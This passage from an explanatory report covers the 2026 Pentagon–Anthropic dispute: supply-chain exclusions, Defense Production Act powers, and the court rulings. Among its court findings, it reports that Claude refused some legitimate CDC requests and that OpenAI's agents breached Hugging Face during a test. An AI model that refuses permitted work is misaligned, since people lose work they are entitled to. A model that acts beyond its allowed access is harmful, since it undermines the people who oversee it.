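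The share also fell quickly. When the Pentagon cancelled the agreement in February, Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's expected revenue for the year at $18 billion or more. The company took in almost that much in the third quarter alone. When a supplier grows this fast and a buyer's spending stays level, the buyer loses most of its financial influence within months, whereas the same decline took years in the chip industry of the 1960s.

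### Why the Pentagon's influence exceeds its spending

A defence contractor has to follow the Pentagon's rules on the software it uses in Pentagon work, and may have to hold its subcontractors to them too. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in March 2026, the exclusion therefore also affected its contractors. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court that upheld the exclusion. The court described the risk as the use of Claude in the department's systems "by the Department or its contractors". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors and subcontractors who rely on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption. A contractor could keep Claude for its civilian business and use another model for military work, but running two sets of tools costs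 more, so a cautious company may drop Claude altogether.

Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in missed business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which relays reports by Reuters and Al Jazeera. Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of the agreement it lost. No court has confirmed the estimate, and Anthropic has a reason to estimate high because it is suing. Still, Fortune also wrote at the time that the reaction of other businesses was a larger threat than the lost contract.

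The Pentagon makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's own terms, which also bind contractors. In a television interview in November 2026, the day after Anthropic listed its shares, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued that a supplier that bars weapons development is of little use to a department whose contractors develop weapons (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On this view, the Pentagon excludes Anthropic because of its contractors, and the exclusion hurts the company through those same contractors.

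The Pentagon could also put pressure on AI developers less directly, through cloud companies. Several of the companies that rent computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the May agreements, and they already run systems for the government. OpenAI changed its contract with Microsoft so that it could sell to national security customers through rival clouds, and then arranged to do so through Amazon, according to a news story that LexisNexis republished. A developer would find it hard to reach classified networks without a cloud company willing to host its models. The Pentagon would have more difficulty getting cloud companies to act against a developer's civilian business. Amazon and Google, for example, would have strong reasons to resist a move against Anthropic, because it is their customer and they own part of it.

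Developers also want government work for reasons besides money. Only a government can give a laboratory classified problems to work on, and the same LexisNexis story says that large corporate clients often take sensitive public work as a sign of reliability. The low prices developers have accepted support this. In August 2025, GSA (2025), the federal purchasing agency, announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1.

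Rival suppliers make the Pentagon's threat to leave more credible. The Pentagon reached a deal with xAI for classified systems in February 2026, while it was still negotiating with Anthropic, and OpenAI announced its own agreement on 28 February, the day after Anthropic's deadline. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its limits. Even so, the Pentagon could not change supplier at once. It gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Claude and used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker.

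The pressure did not make Anthropic accept the Pentagon's terms. The company's revenue multiplied during the dispute, and it kept selling to the rest of the government. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that on 27 October 2026 the company announced a new discount agreement for federal, state and local bodies. Anthropic says that about 500 government organisations use Claude and that use in federal civilian agencies grew about twentyfold in a year, though nobody has independently checked these figures. The exclusion may have had more effect on other developers, who saw what could happen if they refused, but this is hard to tell because xAI agreed before the exclusion and may have needed no persuading.

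### What the Pentagon asked of the models

The Intercept, a news site, sued for the contract records and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, covering the July 2025 agreements and later amendments. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". All four agreements also include an information-sharing clause that sets up a two-way exchange of data. This creates a closer relationship than a software licence usually does. It gives the Pentagon a way to influence products during development, and the developers a way to influence how the armed forces use them.

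The most disputed passage concerns refusals. Developers train their models to decline some requests, such as help with making weapons, and military users may face the same restrictions. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an amended OpenAI contract in the released files, labelled P00003, calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected this wording, that the Pentagon agreed to remove it, and that the released document is an earlier draft.

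It is unclear whether OpenAI accepted the clause, because the evidence conflicts. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents is marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003, but it does not show whether that version included the clause. A government lawyer first confirmed that the released text was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. OpenAI's own account confirms that the Pentagon proposed the clause.

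If OpenAI's account of the episode is right, the company successfully refused a term and kept the customer. OpenAI has published another limit that it says the Pentagon accepted, which bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through commercially purchased personal data.

The Pentagon has since adopted standard contract language about what models produce. Guidance from October 2026, issued under an earlier order by President Trump, requires "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" from language models. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, a contractor must answer a written complaint about an output within 15 business days, and the guidance also covers subcontractors that help provide the AI. Officials may adapt the wording to each purchase. The guidance treats these clauses as material terms, so the Pentagon can act against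 a company that fails to correct a violation. Developers that want these contracts may have to document their training and safeguards, which gives the Pentagon some knowledge of how the models work as well as influence over their answers.

### Why the Pentagon signed suppliers of open-weight models

The Pentagon could retrain an open-weight model on its own machines to refuse less often, without having to ask the developer. It could also add classified data without showing it to the developer.

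These advantages, and the fact that no supplier can withdraw a downloaded model, probably explain why the May list includes Nvidia and Reflection. Nvidia's agreement centres on its open Nemotron models, according to TechSpot, and Reflection is a start-up that plans to release open models. In its announcement, the Pentagon does not discuss open weights and says only that it wants to avoid "vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier. Another motive, according to TechSpot, is that American officials want domestic open models to compete with the Chinese ones spreading abroad.

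Using open-weight models would address only part of the Pentagon's concern about suppliers. In the Anthropic case, the appeals court relied partly on the fact that the company trained the model and could in theory update it, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains. The Pentagon could refuse updates to an open-weight model on its own network, but the developer would still have trained it. The Pentagon would also need engineers to adapt and test the model, work a commercial supplier would otherwise do.

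Reflection had not released a model when the Pentagon signed it, and Warren asked what criteria had led the department to choose it. Nvidia's Nemotron was available immediately, but replacing a closed model with it would leave the Pentagon dependent on Nvidia for both software and chips. An open model can help the Pentagon in negotiations even if it is weaker than the best closed models, provided that it is good enough for the work in dispute. Developers of the newest closed models keep more of their bargaining power when the work is too demanding for any other model.

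## Which laws let a government command an AI company?

When bargaining fails, a government can give a company a legal order. The main American law for this is the Defense Production Act, which President Truman signed in September 1950, early in the Korean War. It lets the president pay for new production, demand information from companies and require them to put defence work ahead of their other work. Other governments have their own emergency laws, such as China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010.

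The Act gives the US government a strong claim on things a company already sells, such as time on its computers. The government's authority under the Act to make a developer retrain a model is much less certain, and no court has ruled on the question.

### The three parts of the Act

Congress gave the Defense Production Act seven titles in 1950. In 1953 it let four of them expire, including the one that let the government requisition property, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. Titles I, III and VII remain.

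Title I lets the president require any firm that he finds capable of filling a defence order to accept it and fill it before other customers' orders. These "rated orders" are routine. By its own estimate the Pentagon places about 300,000 a year, mostly with contractors that want the work anyway. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities by deciding who receives them and on what conditions, though presidents have seldom used this power since the Korean War. Wilful disobedience carries a fine of up to $10,000 under the Act, which is trivial for a large developer, or up to a year in prison, a serious penalty for its executives.

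The president needs more justification to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. He must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing civilian buyers appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), an overview written for lawmakers, describes these findings as a condition for any use of Title I. The statute requires them only for controlling general distribution, so a single rated order for computing power would probably not need them.

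An executive order divides the president's powers among departments by type of goods. The Department of Energy is responsible for energy, and the Commerce Department for most industrial goods and services, which would include computing. Commerce, a civilian department, lets the Pentagon place rated orders but requires it to follow Commerce regulations. Commerce officials also help settle disputes with suppliers.

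Title III lets the president make or guarantee loans, buy goods, promise future purchases and subsidise production. According to the Congressional Research Service, purchases and subsidies above $50 million to address a single shortfall normally need an act of Congress, though the president can waive many of the conditions in an emergency. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal 2020. For fiscal 2027 alone, the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion, including $6.8 billion for chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions.

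Recent presidents have used Title III for much more than weapons. On 22 October 2026 President Trump declared oil production and refining essential to national defence, which allowed federal funding for them (Reuters, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that an ever wider definition of national defence has turned the Act into a general tool of economic intervention. If oil refining counts as essential to national defence, an AI developer would have little chance of persuading a court that military AI does not, and would have better arguments about what the government may order.

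Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony when necessary to enforce or administer the Act. It also allows voluntary agreements, in which competing firms coordinate for national defence and gain a defence against antitrust claims. AI laboratories could use one to share security information or divide up scarce computing power. The president must first find that there may be a direct threat to national defence or to preparations for it. Trump made such a finding in a memorandum on munitions to the defence secretary, dated 11 June 2026 and quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

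### In force until 11 December 2026

Most of the Act's provisions expire unless Congress renews them. Congress has renewed them at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, but let them lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. They now expire on 11 December 2026. A stopgap spending law, whose text appears in the Congressional Record on GovInfo, moved the date from 30 September and changed nothing else in the Act. Trump signed it on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

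Four sections of the act never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). They include the protection from liability for companies that obey orders, the rules on voluntary agreements and the legal basis for reviewing foreign investment. If the rest lapsed in December, the president could not issue new rated orders until Congress acted.

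The annual defence bill that the House of Representatives passed in July would renew the Act through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. The two chambers had not agreed on a final bill by mid-November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls its prospects uncertain.

A separate reform bill, which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April, would let the president use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. This limit might be weaker than it seems, because dozens of national emergencies are already in force, including one about foreign cyber attacks, and a president might well find one that fits an order for AI.

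### How two presidents turned the Act on AI developers

President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act's information powers in his executive order on AI of October 2023. Developers had to tell the government about training runs that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, how they protected the resulting weights, and how the models performed in safety tests. The order gave officials no say over what developers built. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) described the plan in January 2024, when the first reports were due. The Commerce Department later proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports but never adopted it, and Trump repealed the order in January 2025. Critics had argued that Biden was using a law about defence production to regulate AI safety in general, but no court ruled on that argument.

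The Trump administration threatened to go further in a dispute with Anthropic, which did not allow the Pentagon to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Officials warned that if he refused, they might declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or invoke the Act and use the software anyway, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). The AP reported that by Thursday the Pentagon's chief spokesman was threatening only to end the contract and exclude the company. The Pentagon never issued an order under the Act.

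The R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* argues that the two threats contradicted each other, because within one week the government treated the same technology as both indispensable and dangerous. They do contradict each other if officials wanted to compel and exclude the company at the same time. But a government can need a product and distrust its maker, and it is most likely to consider compulsion when both are true.

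The threat also drew criticism from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, who warned that using the Act against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). That support matters more than usual because the Act is due to expire within months.

Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the day after the meeting, that the legal answer depends on what the government demands and that the statute's ambiguities help both sides. Two hypothetical orders, one for computing power and one for a retrained model, show the difference.

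### An order for data-centre capacity

Suppose a cloud company has promised 20,000 AI chips to a drug maker for a year starting 1 March. The Pentagon wants 12,000 chips for cyber defence starting the same day, and the company has only 3,000 idle.

The Pentagon first needs a written finding that the programme promotes national defence. The defence secretary can make this finding for military programmes. The Pentagon then sends an order with a priority rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the order is rated. Most orders are rated DO. Orders for the few highest-priority programmes are rated DX and take precedence over DO orders.

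Commerce's regulations give the company 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. It may refuse if it does not supply what the Pentagon wants or if the Pentagon will not meet its regular terms of sale, although Commerce can direct it to accept anyway. Neither exception is much use to a firm that rents out chips every day. If the company could not have the chips ready by 1 March, it would have to reject that date and offer the earliest one it could meet.

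After accepting, the company assigns its 3,000 idle chips to the Pentagon and diverts 9,000 from the drug maker, which is left with 11,000. If the company needs extra cooling equipment for the order, it must pass the priority rating on to its own suppliers, whose civilian customers may also have to wait.

The drug maker could sue for breach of contract but would probably lose. Under section 707 of the Act, nobody is liable for damages resulting "directly or indirectly" from obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Judges have interpreted the Act in suppliers' favor. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court overturned a jury's award of about $24.5 million to an airline whose jets had arrived late, because the manufacturer had put military work first during the Vietnam War, partly at the informal request of officials. The cloud company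 would have a weaker defense if it took 15,000 chips from the drug maker and blamed the Pentagon for all of them.

The drug maker would also struggle to get compensation from the government. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a firm had a valuable contract to buy steel from a steelmaker whose whole output the government requisitioned during the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it, and owed the buyer nothing. In 1931 the Court ruled in favour of a paper company because the government's demand for electricity had deprived the company of river water it had a property right to use. A customer that leases a data centre may therefore have a better claim than one that only has a contract for cloud services.

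The Pentagon pays the cloud company for the chips, so most of the loss falls on the displaced customer. That customer could be an AI developer that rents its chips, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The government would still need a genuine defence use for the chips it took.

### An order to retrain a model

Now suppose the Pentagon orders a developer to supply its latest model, retrained so that it no longer refuses requests about targeting or surveillance.

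A milder order would require the developer to supply its existing model without the contractual limits on its use. Because the developer already sells this service, the dispute would be about terms. A developer that applies the same limits to every customer could call them its regular terms of sale. The government could reply that this phrase covers price, payment and delivery, not how an army uses what it buys. An order to retrain the model would raise the same dispute and several harder ones.

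Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the AP that the government had never used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. He and others say a company can resist an order for something it does not already produce. jhallard imagines the developer also arguing that the Pentagon cannot specify the product, because researchers do not fully understand how a model's refusals relate to its intelligence.

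The government would first cite the statute, which lets it give orders to anyone "capable of their performance". That test covers more than the products on a company's price list. Developers also adapt their models for particular customers. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models that was built for national security agencies and refuses less often when handling classified material. A government lawyer could argue that the retrained model is another variation on the same service.

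The history of the Defense Production Act doesn't show whether the government can force an unwilling company to make a new kind of product. In March 2020 Trump invoked the Act to have General Motors build ventilators, which it had never made, but the company was already preparing to build them with a specialist firm and did not fight the order. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told the AP that the government might try to overrule a refusal by Anthropic, and that a lawsuit was realistic if neither side backed down.

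Even if the retrained model counts as an existing service, it is unclear whether the state may dictate its design. Armed forces routinely specify the design of weapons, but their suppliers have agreed to build them. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), writing for the law firm Jones Walker, describe the February threat as an attempt to make a private company redesign the safety architecture of its product. They call it probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history, which seems too strong because no order was issued. The allocation power helps the government most, since it lets the president distribute services on whatever conditions he considers necessary. A court might doubt that Congress meant those words to cover the inner workings of a product. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims a power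 of great economic and political importance. But judges usually defer more to the president on national security.

The developer could also rely on freedom of speech. American appeals courts have treated computer source code as protected expression, and in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) the Supreme Court held that a state could not force a designer to create websites whose message she rejected. The developer would argue that it expresses its own moral judgments when it writes the principles and examples that teach a model what to refuse. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI obtained a court order requiring it to write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case.

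Legal scholars disagree about how far this protection extends to AI. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the law often protects what a model produces, because of the rights of the people who create and use it. Peter Salib argued the opposite in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), because developers neither know nor intend a model's particular outputs. The government could also cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court let Congress withhold federal money from universities that refused to admit military recruiters. The Court reasoned that hosting recruiters is conduct rather than speech, and that nobody would mistake it for the university's own opinion. The same reasoning could apply to supplying a model that only soldiers on a classified network can use.

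Courts generally avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on the wording of a statute, so they would probably consider the argument about existing products first. A Pentagon victory might be worth little by the time it came, because the department would soon have to demand the next model, as jhallard points out.

### Seizure, compensation, patents and secrecy

In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to do so. Judges now mostly follow Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He wrote that a president's power is strongest when he acts with the approval of Congress, weakest when he acts against its will, and uncertain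 when Congress has been silent. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle strikes.

A president who seized an AI laboratory under his general powers would have less legal support than Truman had when he seized the steel mills in 1952. The requisition title of the Defense Production Act was in force then, though Truman did not use it, but it expired in 1953. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president take possession of a plant if its owner refuses an order for articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. Lawyers would argue over whether this law, written for factories and mines, could cover a general-purpose model that runs in rented data centres. Congress could also pass a new law authorising such a seizure.

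Even with legal authority, the government would have to pay for what it took. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", normally the market value, for private property taken for public use. Temporary seizures can be expensive too. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim for the value of its customer base as well as for the plant. An AI developer could lose far more customers than a laundry during a few months of army management. The Court has also recognised trade secrets as property, so a government that copied a model's weights without consent might owe compensation even if it did not take over the company.

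Patents are easier for the government to use. Under section 1498 of the US judicial code, the government and its authorised contractors may use any patented invention without permission. The owner can sue for reasonable compensation but cannot stop the use, much as happened with wireless patents in the First World War. This power would help the Pentagon if a patent blocked one of its own projects, but it would not provide a model's weights or the unpublished methods behind them, which developers protect mainly through secrecy.

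The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid publication of an invention when someone applies for a patent on it. If the Pentagon or another defence agency tells the Patent Office that disclosure would harm national security, the Office orders the applicant to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, but the Office can renew it repeatedly. The applicant may claim compensation, and faces up to two years in prison for violating the order by publishing. The Office cannot issue an order on a training method if the laboratory never applies for a patent on it.

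Members of Congress have proposed powers specific to AI. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill excludes incidents during structured tests, so it probably would not have covered the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which began in such a test.

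Another bill would give the armed forces a more direct role by requiring developers to let the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, examine powerful models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Such access is voluntary under Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which also rules out using its framework as a basis for compulsory licences. Neither bill had become law by late November.

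### Why seizure would not secure the staff

Congress excluded contracts of employment from the priority power in Title I of the Defense Production Act, so the president cannot use a rated order to make a researcher work for a particular employer. Title VII instead lets the government keep a reserve of industry executives who have agreed to serve in an emergency. Outside a military draft, which the United States last used in 1973, the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on forced labour also prevents the state from compelling people to stay in their jobs. California, where most of the leading laboratories are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

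jhallard expects the damage to begin before anyone resigns. In his imagined case, the developer delivers the retrained model, but it takes twice as long as usual because people work shorter hours and put more effort into protecting themselves with paperwork. Three or four senior researchers then leave within a month, probably starting with those who work on making models safe. Investors begin to worry that the government will take what they are paying for, and the company struggles to meet its bills for computing power. The government guarantees those bills and gets board seats in return, along with more classified work that only staff with security clearances can do.

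Each step is plausible, but the scenario depends on the staff objecting to the order. Higher pay could persuade some of them to stay. And if AI models take over more of the research, a government that held the weights and the computers would need fewer of the staff.

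## What did the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic establish?

For now, the Pentagon can refuse to use Claude and can bar its contractors from using it in their military work. It used two separate laws to exclude Anthropic from military work. In August 2026 a federal court in California set aside the exclusion under one law, and in September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion under the other. The Pentagon also threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude but never tried to, and no court has decided whether it could force a developer to supply a model.

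### How the talks broke down

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example. But they always ruled out "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which Claude would identify a target, decide to attack it and launch the weapon without a human decision. These limits caused no trouble at first. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. A prototype agreement followed in July 2025.

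That autumn the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From December Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts, which presumably left Michael less room to compromise.

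Anthropic described the limits mainly as a judgement about its product. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The company also objected on moral grounds, and said in its evidence that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" of its founding. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

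The Pentagon saw the limits as a private veto over military decisions. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports Amodei's position that the limits concerned broad areas of use and "not operational decision-making". Both descriptions can be partly right, because a supplier that has to approve exceptions has some say in operations even if it never asks to plan them.

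Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, attended, and the government does not dispute her account. She says Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses or be either excluded or compelled to comply. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

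### The announcements and the formal exclusion

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that depended on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon and Google from renting Anthropic the computers it relies on.

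Some agencies acted within hours. The federal purchasing agency suspended Claude on its AI platform, the personnel office blocked it, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic.

The Pentagon put its reasons in writing afterwards, in a four-page memo that Michael signed on Monday 2 March. He argued that the department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that this risk had grown as the company became more hostile in the press. On 3 March Hegseth made formal determinations under both laws, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. According to Bot Mutiny, the California court dates this order to 5 March and the D.C.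 Circuit dates it to 6 March.

Michael kept negotiating anyway. On the morning of 4 March he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in both courts.

### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Congress passed the older law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, because it feared that a global technology industry had left Pentagon systems open to attack. The newer one, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both require an official to find that an exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but they differ in whom and what they cover.

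| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the law protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence and command | Information technology that agencies use, and the data on it |
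| Notice to the supplier | Not required in advance, but Congress must receive an explanation | Required in advance, with a chance to reply, unless the need is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| Result for Anthropic | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

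Judge Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. She read "sabotage" and "subvert" as referring to covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and not to openly refusing a contract term. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions had described the danger as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The government argued that Anthropic's public hostility made sabotage more likely if the talks went badly. Lin found no evidence for this, and warned that by the same reasoning a supplier could count as an adversary for bargaining stubbornly.

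The technical evidence also favoured Anthropic. The company said, and the government did not dispute, that it cannot see, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Each update is a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later, he wrote only about the risk from updates. By the summer, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

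Lin also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. Hegseth's letters to Congress left out the required discussion of less intrusive measures.

Lin also looked beyond section 3252 and held that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising the government, which the First Amendment forbids. The day after Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" in a post and Trump called it "radical left" in another. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because the company had kept the two limits for two years and no one in government had raised a supply-chain concern. She took the government's earlier threat to compel the company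 as a further sign that officials did not fear sabotage. She also held that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before acting, since the company could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about remote access.

Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic was the easiest point to decide, because the government conceded that no statute allowed it. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

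Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, criticised Lin's ruling the next day. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over its lawful uses.

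### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

That uncertainty was central to the appeals court's decision. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They started from the fact that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution, and blocks some tasks outright, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons. They held that a company that trains such restrictions into a model "manipulates" its design and operation, in the plain sense of the word.

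Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must imply bad intent because Congress had placed it beside "sabotage" and "maliciously". The majority disagreed, writing that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority distinguished the law it was applying from Section 3252, which is narrower.

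The majority also thought the Pentagon had good reason to worry. Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once, and there had been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. Katsas wrote that because Anthropic could build its contract terms into Claude's training, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

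Lin had considered what seem to be some of the same incidents and reached a different conclusion. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude refused some of its requests. But the agency was using the commercial version rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude in a conversation with a software vendor, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The CDC refusals are weak evidence of how the military version would behave in combat. But they do show that Anthropic's training can block legitimate government work, and under the majority's reading, the law requires no conduct more hostile than that.

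The majority rejected the free speech claim because it concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It held that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards. According to The Vanguard USA, the majority considered procedural shortfalls harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind.

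Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

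Her objection is strong because all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. If such training counts as manipulation, the definition covers nearly every frontier model, including those the Pentagon uses. The requirement that an exclusion be necessary still gives suppliers some protection, though perhaps not much in wartime. In April the same three judges had refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. They were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, and they described Anthropic's likely loss as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

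### Where the rulings conflict, and what neither decided

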